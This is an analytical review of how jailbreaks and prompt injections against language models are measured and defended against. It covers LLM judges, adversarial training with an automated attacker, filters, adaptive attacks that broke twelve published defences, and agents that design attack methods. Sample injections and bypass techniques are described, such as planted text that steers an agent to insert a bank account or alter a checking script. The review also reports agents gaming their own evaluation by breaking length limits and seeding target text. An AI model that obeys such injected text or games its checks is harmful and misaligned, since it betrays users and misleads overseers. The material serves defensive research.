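Grading harmful content takes judgement, and human graders are slow and expensive, so most researchers use a language model as the judge. They usually validate it on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, where it tends to agree well with people. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn and colleagues tested whether judges still agree with people when the answers come from attacks. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters,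 both plainly and using four attacks, including PAIR and GCG. People then rated 6,642 of the answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, on a scale from outright refusal to full compliance.

People considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers, about 22%, to be harmful. Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. On answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of these judges, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

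The "coin flip" in the title describes the judges' accuracy on a sample of answers that one judge had already flagged as jailbreaks, rightly or wrongly. The sample therefore left out the obvious refusals, which any judge gets right, and the judges would have looked far more accurate over a full test run. Nobody labelled the answers that the first judge had cleared, so the experiment can't show how many real jailbreaks that judge missed. It does show that a flag from one of these judges is weak evidence of a jailbreak, and attack success rates are calculated by counting these flags.

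Judge errors inflated success rates most for attacks that try many times. Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of a request and can try up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. This happens because the formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 answers, even if all of them are harmless. Multiplying by the share of really harmful answers is a rough correction, since a request with several flagged answers is more likely to include a real success than a request with one. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before counting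 the attack as successful.

### How judge errors hide an improvement

Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected reported rate as

reported rate = t·α + f·(1 − α),

where α is the real success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 attempts, of which 1% really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly flags 5% of failures. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 successes and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 failures. The reported rate is 5.85%, and only about 15% of what the judge flagged is real.

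Now suppose the developer repairs the model and the real rate falls tenfold, to 0.1%. The judge flags 9 real successes and about 500 failures, so the reported rate drops only to about 5.1%, which makes a very good repair look minor.

A tester who knows t and f can solve the equation for α, but the result is very sensitive to f when successes are rare. With the same reported rate of 5.85%, a tester who believed f was 4.5% would calculate a real rate of 1.6%, and one who believed it was 5.5% would get 0.4%. It is usually better to have people read the flagged answers. In the example, they would read 585 answers rather than 10,000, but they would not see the ten successes that the judge missed.

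Judges also make different mistakes with different models, which can make equally vulnerable models appear to differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Yet it reports success rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it tends to flag harmless answers from the first and miss harmful ones from the second. In a real case they cite, judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe answers for harmful ones because of its particular way of answering safely, though they rarely made that mistake with other models.

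Using several judges helps somewhat. Franco passed every apparent jailbreak to five recent models from different companies and counted it only if at least four called it harmful. Between 15.5% and 93.8% of the apparent successes survived, depending on the attack and the target (the highest figure came from a campaign that had used a different model for the first screening). The five judges saw the same 6,840 answers, and GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% of them harmful while Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20.0% harmful. The success rates for TAP and a one-message persuasion attack, taken together, depend heavily on how many votes a jailbreak needs:

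| Model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8 is the easiest model to jailbreak if two votes are enough to count an attempt as a success, and Fable 5.1 is the easiest if three are required. Fable 5 has the lowest success rate at every threshold, but it returned an empty reply to 44% of attempts, and an empty reply can't be harmful. Among the TAP (tree search) attempts that each model answered, the success rates with four votes required were 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Most of Fable 5's lead against TAP therefore came from empty replies, but it kept its lead against persuasion attacks even when empty replies were excluded.

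Agreement among judges doesn't prove a verdict correct either, since Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Franco's judges are much stronger models and may well do better, but nobody has checked them against human labels on that scale. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts against Fable 5.1. About a fifth of the answers in that sample opened with what looked like a refusal and then supplied the substance, for instance by listing manipulation tactics as things to watch out for. A judge that reads only the opening lines would mistake these answers for refusals.

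### What a success is worth to an attacker

A model can comply fully and still give an attacker nothing useful. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model attempted the request, even if the code wouldn't run or the instructions would fail. Schwinn and colleagues also found that more rounds of optimising an attack did not consistently make the answers more harmful. This fits the idea that attacks mostly remove the refusal and do little to improve the answer that follows.

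*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures how accurate a model remains after a jailbreak, using questions with checkable answers, including school mathematics and a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. The experimenters make a model refuse such questions, jailbreak it, and compare its accuracy with that of the original model. The "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy lost, counting only cases where the jailbreak worked. If a model got 80% of the questions right before and 60% after, the tax is 25%. Mathematics is useful because the answers are easy to check, but a jailbreak that impairs arithmetic might do less damage to the model's recall of a memorised recipe.

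More recent measurements score an answer by how far it would advance an actual attack. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) of Scale AI, which red-teams models for paying clients, describe this approach in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. They score the request before anyone reads the answer, because a dangerous answer makes an innocent question look sinister. They then score the answer by what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives working code only has to find a target, but one who receives an explanation of an attack must also write the code. In September 2026 they put 1,849 cyber-misuse prompts to six models and counted an answer only if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The highest rate was 44%, from a model with openly available weights. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

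An answer's value to an attacker also depends on what other tools are available. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores four things: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a running attack, and how easily they can find it. If a jailbreak scores zero on the first, the scoring ends and it is classed as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

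By this standard, some reported jailbreaks don't count. SecurityWeek covered a researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic may be right, but it was judging its own product, and it is much harder to check whether an output provides meaningful uplift than whether the model complied.

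The severity of a prompt injection is easier to see when the goal is concrete, such as sending a secret key to a stranger. But goals vary widely. Among the direct injections that Wallace and colleagues publish, one gets the defender to name the wrong car brand in a sorting task, and another tries to make it write a banned word. An average success rate over goals like these gives naming the wrong car brand the same weight as leaking a password.

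## How found attacks are used to harden a model

Developers use the attacks they find mainly as training material. In adversarial training, a developer inserts attacks into ordinary tasks and adjusts the model's weights until it does those tasks properly anyway. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, which an attacker could fool by slightly altering the pixels. In 2017 Madry and colleagues expressed its aim as

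min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ is the model's weights, x an input, y the correct answer and δ a change that the attacker may make. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and E takes the average over many inputs. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change to each input. The outer part looks for weights that keep the loss low in spite of it.

With images, a program can come close to finding the most damaging change by following the gradient. No program can search all possible strings of text, so a developer can only train on the best attacks its attacker finds, and the trained model may still be vulnerable to those it missed. Earlier training sets came from human red-teamers, prompted models and attacks on live products. Wallace and colleagues argue that these sets were too small, so that models learned the patterns in them and remained vulnerable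 to attackers who adapted.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar cycle at Google. The company continuously ran a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and used the results to make later versions more resistant. Wallace and colleagues group this with earlier work whose attackers were either prompted models or models trained on narrow goals in a few settings. GPT-Red uses the same idea with far more computing power and a much wider range of tasks.

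OpenAI wants its models to learn an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text in a model's input. The system prompt comes first, followed by the developer, the user and the output of tools. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked source. It can therefore use information from a web page but should not let text on the page redirect its work.

In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks for a printable agenda for a children's sports camp. GPT-Red plants text in a search result. The text is written to look like the agent's own reasoning and says the agenda must tell parents to pay into a certain bank account. GPT-5.1 put the account number in the agenda, while GPT-5.6 identified the text as an injection and ignored it. In another example, a planted error message tells a coding agent to change a project's checking script so that it downloads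 and runs a stranger's program. GPT-5.5 made the change, but GPT-5.6 ran the project's real checks, which is what the user needed.

### Copying good behaviour or rewarding it

A developer can teach this behaviour by supervised fine-tuning. Somebody writes or selects a good response to each attack, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response word for word. With reinforcement learning, the developer needs only the attack and a way to grade the outcome. The model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever it did in the ones that scored well.

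Training a model to copy good responses is useful at the start because it can teach the model something it never does on its own. But each example shows only one good response, and the model may pick up superficial features of it, such as an opening remark about having spotted something suspicious. The model also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning gives it that practice, but only if the model already succeeds some of the time.

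How often that happens is easy to estimate for the group-relative recipe, which learns nothing when every attempt in a group gets the same score. If the model resists an attack with probability q, a group of n attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ.

GPT-5.1 resisted one class of attack only 5.2% of the time. At that rate, if all the attacks were equally strong, about 57% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one successful defense to learn from. A model that resists 99.95% of attacks would learn something from fewer than 1 group in 100. Adversarial training therefore stalls unless the attacker improves too. Wallace and colleagues hope for a "flywheel", in which each more robust model helps train a stronger attacker, whose attacks then help train the next model.

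For injections, the reward also depends on finishing the user's task, so a model can't earn the full reward by abandoning anything that looks odd. Refusing is often the right response to a jailbreak, so developers have to include harmless requests elsewhere in the training to discourage unnecessary refusals.

OpenAI first trained GPT-Red alongside a set of defenders that did not include GPT-5.6. After that training finished, OpenAI had GPT-Red generate injections and mixed them into GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning with many ordinary tasks.

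### Filters and quick patches

Developers can also respond to an attack without changing the model, by adding a filter around it. The filter is usually a classifier that checks the user's input or the model's output and blocks anything it flags as dangerous. Some filters, called activation classifiers, check the numbers inside the model while it processes the text. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse when it released GPT-5.6. Automated red-teaming had also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and OpenAI used them to improve its safeguards against such attacks.

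A developer can patch a filter using a few examples of a new attack. The developer has a language model write variations on the examples, adds harmless messages that look similar, retrains the filter on both, and tests it on variations left out of the training. Without the harmless messages, the filter might learn to block a whole subject or style of writing.

This kind of repair can be very effective against the attack that prompted it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, describes a new classifier in Claude Fable 5 that blocks "in over 99% of cases" a jailbreak technique that had led the United States to impose export controls. If the remaining failures happened at random, somebody with 100 tries would have up to a 63% chance of getting through at least once, although a developer can ban an account long before that. The 99% figure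 also covers only the technique that Anthropic already knew about.

Filters have had less success against prompt injections. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that safeguards cut the share of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 that succeeded within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Both the models and the safeguards have changed since then.

A developer also has to choose a filter's threshold. A lower one catches more attacks but blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that it chose a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and that the filters would keep blocking some harmless requests. They blocked fewer of these than Fable 5's filters had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of critical severity in Fable 5.1. The wide margin may be partly responsible,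 but it also blocks some requests from users doing legitimate security work.

### GPT-5.6 on attacks kept out of its training

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways. For one set of tests, Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's indirect injections several times against a defender and ranked them by how often they worked. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. In other tests, GPT-Red generated new attacks against the finished model and could revise them as it went.

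| Test | Author of the attacks | Could the author revise them? | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of the indirect injections, unseen datasets and unseen coding tasks | GPT-Red | No | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Rerun of the 2025 injection contest | GPT-Red | Yes | Under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Injections from the 2025 contest | People | No | None succeeded, after correction of one grading error |
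| Direct injections that imitate the model's reasoning | An attacker that specialised in them | No | Resisted 95.9% |
| Difficult direct injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |

The tests on the top row are the most demanding, and they give evidence that the training carries over to new attacks. A model that had only memorised its training attacks would have struggled with stronger ones in unfamiliar tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted most of them, but between 11% and almost half still worked, depending on the set. OpenAI had chosen these attacks for their strength, so the failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they do show that GPT-5.6 had not learned to ignore planted instructions in general.

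The contest rerun gives a lower success rate partly because it averages over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the bad ones. Wallace and colleagues ran the same exercise on every model from GPT-5.3 onwards, and each release was harder to break than the last. The tests left out the filters and other protections that a live service has, so GPT-Red probably succeeded more often than it would have against one.

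The 0.05% failure rate is the easiest figure to misuse, because it applies only to direct injections. GPT-5.6 failed about 80 times as often, on 4.1% of attempts, when direct injections imitated its own reasoning, even though OpenAI had collected those attacks from a specialist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out that attacks also succeed more often when they arrive through tools and outside content. These indirect results are more relevant to a company that lets an agent read its email.

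None of the tests in the table measures resistance to harmful-content jailbreaks.

### Which attacker trains the best defender

GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which had been through substantial robustness training but without attacks from a strong automated attacker. GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways, including their general ability. A more capable model may detect more injections even without special training.

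Comparisons with newer models have a different problem, which is that the older model had already received some of the same training. Wallace and colleagues say in their announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often on their hardest direct-injection benchmark as OpenAI's best model of four months earlier. But OpenAI had already been training its models with earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the technical paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. The sixfold drop therefore reflects the effect of adding more of this training, along with everything else that changed between the two models.

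A smaller experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better evidence of cause and effect. They trained a small GPT-5-series model to resist direct injections from different attackers. One attacker was a prompted model with fixed weights. Another also had fixed weights but could test its attacks on the defender and refine them. The last trained through self-play, so it kept improving along with the defender. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust on tests kept out of training.

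The researchers deliberately varied the attacker, so we can attribute the result to the attacker with much more confidence than we could the gap between two commercial releases. The result also fits how reinforcement learning works, since a defender learns nothing from attacks it always resists.

The scoring may favour self-play, though. Wallace and colleagues averaged results over benchmarks for direct injection, and five of the six they describe consist largely or wholly of attacks from trained attackers. Self-play trains the defender against such an attacker, so its training probably included similar attacks. The sixth benchmark, Tensor Trust, comes from an online game in which people try to trick models into granting access without the password. A separate result for Tensor Trust would be a fairer test of the three training methods than the average.

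The experiment also had no defender trained on attacks written by people, so it doesn't show whether GPT-Red produces better training material than a large human contest. It used one small model and only direct injections. One could reasonably guess that the ranking would be the same for agents that read hostile web pages, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

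Much of this evidence is open to objection because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from its own GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red to measure the improvement. GPT-5.6 might have learned to resist only the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write, in which case an attacker that uses other kinds could still succeed. Testing in new scenarios doesn't rule this out, because GPT-Red writes those attacks too.

Two results are some evidence that GPT-5.6 learned more than how to recognise GPT-Red's style. OpenAI kept the human contestants' injections out of training, yet none of them worked on GPT-5.6. The model also did better than GPT-5.1 on Tensor Trust.

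However, the contest attacks were not very strong. In OpenAI's comparison, people had succeeded in only 13% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, which had no training from GPT-Red, so there was little room for improvement. Contestants also wrote the attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, so they could not study its answers and try again.

Newer attacks from outside OpenAI were harder to resist. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by Gray Swan, a firm that specialises in attacking AI systems. Gray Swan selected 1,810 indirect injections from its contests in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 27.0% chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested.

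This result is consistent with the perfect score on the older attacks, which covered only agents calling software functions. The newer set covers more kinds of work, Gray Swan chose the attacks, and the model has to resist 15 attempts. But the newer result limits what we can conclude from the perfect score, since GPT-5.6 had learned to resist one collection of human attacks completely and a later collection still got through fairly often.

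### GPT-6 Astra and the evidence on jailbreaks

OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The share of GPT-Red's indirect injection queries that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so GPT-Red's success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, 100 tries at each scenario would have broken at most 98% of scenarios before and at most 19% afterwards. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%, and OpenAI now considers that test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

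On Gray Swan's attacks, the chance of the model failing within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. This roughly threefold improvement is far smaller than the one against GPT-Red. The difference may be partly because one test counts single attempts and the other counts 15 together, and partly because GPT-Red was used for both training and testing. Gray Swan also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so training may not account for all of the threefold improvement.

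The Astra card also includes jailbreak results with the production filters turned off. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of harmful requests about biology, violence and cyberattacks, using prompts that attackers including GPT-Red had written to break earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that had supplied none of Astra's training data, which is a more direct response to the objection about reusing one attacker. OpenAI reports that Astra refused at high rates and that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse.

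The comparison with the older models exaggerates the improvement, as OpenAI partly acknowledges. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all attacks, but their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the attacks that beat the first model, the first will resist none of them and the second will resist 90%, even though the two are equally robust. A similar but milder effect may have widened the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 on attacks that imitate a model's reasoning, because those attacks drew attention by working so well on older models.

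In a second jailbreak test, automated attackers could converse with the model and adapt their approach to its answers. The model passed only if it gave no harmful help in a set number of attacks, so a larger number made the test harder. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI had not used these attackers in training, and says they were quite different from those it had used. The result is therefore better evidence of protection against unfamiliar jailbreaks than results from a fixed list of jailbreaks, although the attackers came from OpenAI's own red-teaming.

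Astra's results could come from its new training data and greater general ability as well as from training on found attacks. OpenAI has not published a controlled comparison for jailbreaks like the one it ran for direct injections.

### The cost in refused work

Hardening can make a model worse at legitimate tasks that resemble attacks. For example, a user might ask an agent to do everything on a to-do list saved in a file. The agent should follow those instructions because the user asked it to. A model trained too heavily to distrust files could ignore the list, and it would still get a perfect score on a test that contained only attacks.

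Wallace and colleagues say they tested GPT-5.6 for over-refusal and general ability and found that its normal capabilities were unaffected. They conclude that the model became more robust by resisting malicious instructions rather than by refusing more work. This is plausible because the defender had to complete its tasks to earn a reward during training. But they give no figures for over-refusal, so readers can't tell how much it would have to increase for the tests to detect it.

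OpenAI reports that Astra is a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on requests about sensitive subjects, meaning it handled harmful requests more safely and was more helpful with legitimate ones. OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users its systems flag as high-risk. This spares most users the extra refusals, but innocent users flagged by mistake will be refused more often.

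Anthropic's recent models show that resistance to injections and willingness to help can change independently. Claude Sonnet 5 resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6 and, in cyber-related coding tests, refuses malicious requests much more reliably. Anthropic acknowledges that it also refuses more legitimate requests in those tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 shows that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and dual-use security work most often, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Those tests left out the production safeguards, so Anthropic's filters have to stop some of the requests that the model itself would accept.

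## Attackers who adapt after the defence is fixed

A developer has to choose a defence before releasing a model, and attackers can then study that defence and design or revise attacks to beat it. These are called adaptive attacks, as distinct from static attacks, which are written in advance and not changed in response to the defence. Many defences stop nearly all static attacks but fail against adaptive ones, which is the main reason to think that attackers will stay ahead.

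Developers also have to block every attack, because an attacker needs only one success. If a developer blocked each of the 34 injection techniques in Damianakis and Psounis's classification with 99% reliability, and the failures were independent, there would still be a 29% chance that at least one technique worked. Attackers also benefit from general progress in AI, because a better chat model can be a better attacker even without new research on attacks.

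Nasr and colleagues point out that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image classifier defences published at leading conferences. They suspected that defences for language models would do no better.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published attacks on 12 defences. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The researchers used four kinds of attack: gradient search, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested the changes, and a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence they chose the methods that seemed most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the grader.

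| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's task | Injections | Over 95% for each |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Injections | Every case tested |
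| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the input | Injections | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | Injections | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a hidden test task | Injections | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Injections | 95% |

The researchers tested different defences on different benchmarks, so the percentages aren't comparable across defences. Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target harmful-content jailbreaks.

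The results for Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the most relevant to automated red-teaming, because their designers generated attacks and trained models to resist them. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, static attacks succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time, and the evolutionary search raised that to 96%. The attacker had an easier goal against StruQ, which was to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of doing its task. Most of the successful attacks on these defences used the familiar technique of imitating instructions from a higher authority. The models had learned to resist only particular examples of it.

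Nasr and colleagues do not rule out training on attacks as a defence. In image recognition, training on a fixed collection of attacks failed in the same way, but training gave real protection when a program kept searching for new attacks against the current model throughout the process. That protection covered only the types of attack included in the search. Self-play also searches for new attacks as the model trains, so the failure of the three trained defences doesn't show that self-play would fail.

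GPT-5.6 falls somewhere in between. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than the ones behind those three defences, but it had finished its own training before it produced attacks for GPT-5.6. Data Sentinel is another reason for caution, because searching for attacks during training helps only if the search is good enough. Its designers trained it against attacks optimised to beat it and reported that it missed almost none, yet Nasr and colleagues bypassed it every time.

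Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker but was not essential. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% with a full description. Attackers had a bigger advantage against filters because they received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a company's customers rarely get.

On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the human contestants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%. The human result combines the work of hundreds of people, so it isn't a typical attacker's success rate, but a developer relying on the search alone would have missed almost a third of those failures. GPT-Red's lead over human contestants nine months later suggests that automated attackers have since improved, although the two comparisons measure success differently.

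The experiments don't show how much any of these defences would slow an attacker down. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, as is normal in security research, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". But a developer who only hopes to make attacks too expensive for most people also needs to know how much each success costs.

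### Agents that design new attack methods

Nasr and colleagues relied on people to adapt the attack methods. *Claudini* (March 2026, since revised) uses AI agents instead. The agents write programs that search for attacks, whereas in PAIR and GPT-Red a language model writes the attacks directly.

The agent is Claude Opus 4.6 in most experiments. It starts with the code and results of more than 30 published methods, most of them descended from GCG. In each round, it reads the results so far, writes a new method, runs it with a fixed amount of computing and uses the outcome to plan the next one. A typical run lasts about 100 rounds. The researchers then test the new methods on cases the agent never had access to.

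The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open filter from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The attacker adds a string of tokens to a harmful request so that the filter labels it safe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method fooled the filter 48% of the time. Two independent runs of Claudini produced quite different methods, which fooled it 75% and 80% of the time. Fooling the filter is only part of a jailbreak, since the model behind it could still refuse the request.

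The other main test was on the 70-billion-parameter version of MetaSecAlign, the trained defence that Nasr and colleagues had already broken by other means. The agent developed its methods on three unrelated models by trying to force them to output random tokens. The best of these methods then made MetaSecAlign print a chosen word in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after careful tuning. The model was already weak, which makes the rise to 100% less impressive, but the agent achieved it without ever having worked on this model or on prompt injection.

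Most of the improvement came from combining existing methods and adjusting their settings. The few ideas that looked new were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG and an internet connection, its lowest loss on the random-token task was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the full library. GPT-5.5 also did much worse without the library, with a lowest loss of 6.03 compared with 1.06.

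The agents also cheated. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude started exceeding the permitted length of the string and searching for lucky random seeds, which improved its score in development but didn't help on the held-out cases. GPT-5.5 lowered the loss by putting the target text into its own starting input. A developer using agents like these needs held-out tests for the attacks as well as for the defence.

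*Claudini* shows that an agent can make existing attack techniques much more effective without supervision. Developers who test a defence using published attacks at their default settings will therefore overestimate how well it works. The paper recommends treating this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence, which seems right given how little human work it takes.

The same results help defenders, because the methods need the target's weights. For closed models such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's, only the company itself can use these methods. An outsider could still develop attack strings on open models and try them elsewhere, as Zou and colleagues did in 2023. But according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, such strings now transfer less well because companies train their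 models in increasingly different ways.

The agents' dependence on the library may not mean that new techniques are scarce. The researchers suspect that their set-up held the agents back by making them complete a full attack run before learning anything, and Opus 4.6 is several releases old. Even without new ideas, the agents kept finding stronger attacks by combining old ones, though it would be reasonable to expect fewer surprises if every advance were a recombination.

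### The capability gap between attacker and target

A more capable model may be better both at writing attacks and at recognising them. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how these two effects balance across more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets. They tested four methods that rely on a prompted attacker, including PAIR and TAP, on 50 harmful requests, and counted the attacker as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked. The tests covered jailbreaks for harmful content, not prompt injections.

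An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its capability, measured by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Scores in social sciences such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and engineering, perhaps because these attacks depend on persuasion.

For a given target, success depended on the gap between the two models. Panfilov and colleagues define the gap as

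δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). This transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few points represent a larger difference. Their median fit across most of the targets is

logit(success rate) = 1.73·δ − 0.79.

When the attacker and target are equally capable (δ = 0), the attacker succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker that scores 60% succeeds on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%. If they swap roles, the rate falls to 10%.

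The formula predicts that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve, because a person's abilities stay roughly fixed. Panfilov and colleagues represent a human attacker by a score of 89.8%, for which the formula predicts an 11% success rate against a model scoring 95% and under 1% against one scoring 99%. But a deployed model is also fixed, and attackers keep getting better models. Against a target scoring 60%, an attacker with the same score would succeed on 31% of requests, and a later one scoring 80% would succeed on 71%.

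The forecast for human attackers is the weaker of these predictions because it models a skilled attacker as someone with a good exam score who uses one of four known methods. Real experts invent methods and apply what they learn from one request to the next. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that special training could make a model a much better attacker than its general ability suggests. GPT-Red is an example, since it was trained from GPT-5.5 and is a better attacker.

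The claim that more capable models are harder to break is also contested. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Panfilov and colleagues had found a close relationship between the two (R² = 0.83), but only after leaving out four early Llama models that were much more robust than their scores predicted.

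Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. Panfilov and colleagues included targets as small as one billion parameters, and a relationship that is clear across such a wide range can disappear among models near the frontier. The two studies agree that safety work can make a model much more robust than its capability would suggest. The Institute also says that greater capability can make a model easier to attack, because attackers can get past a filter by using a language or code that the model can read but the filter can't.

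### The time and money needed to break a model

The Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, on systems released six months apart, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. An expert could break the earlier system using a publicly known weakness, but had to find a new jailbreak for the later one. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer, so the added time improves security even though experts eventually broke both systems.

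The Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, but these produced answers almost as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

Protection was also uneven. Davies, a researcher at the Institute, gave times of about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests to the same model in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). The seven-hour figure therefore applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects, not to a whole product. Davies attributes the gains to developers' effort and investment rather than to the models becoming more capable.

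Penligent, a security vendor, reports more recent evidence from OpenAI's documentation. The Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release in July 2026, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools to look for software flaws. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported jailbreaks, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. We can't compare these times directly with the earlier seven hours because the subject and the safeguards were different, but they show that experts could still break a leading model in the time a serious attacker could devote to it.

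Expert time is a less useful measure when software does the searching. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates a cost in dollars instead. The nonprofit broke known jailbreaks into components, wrote a program to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

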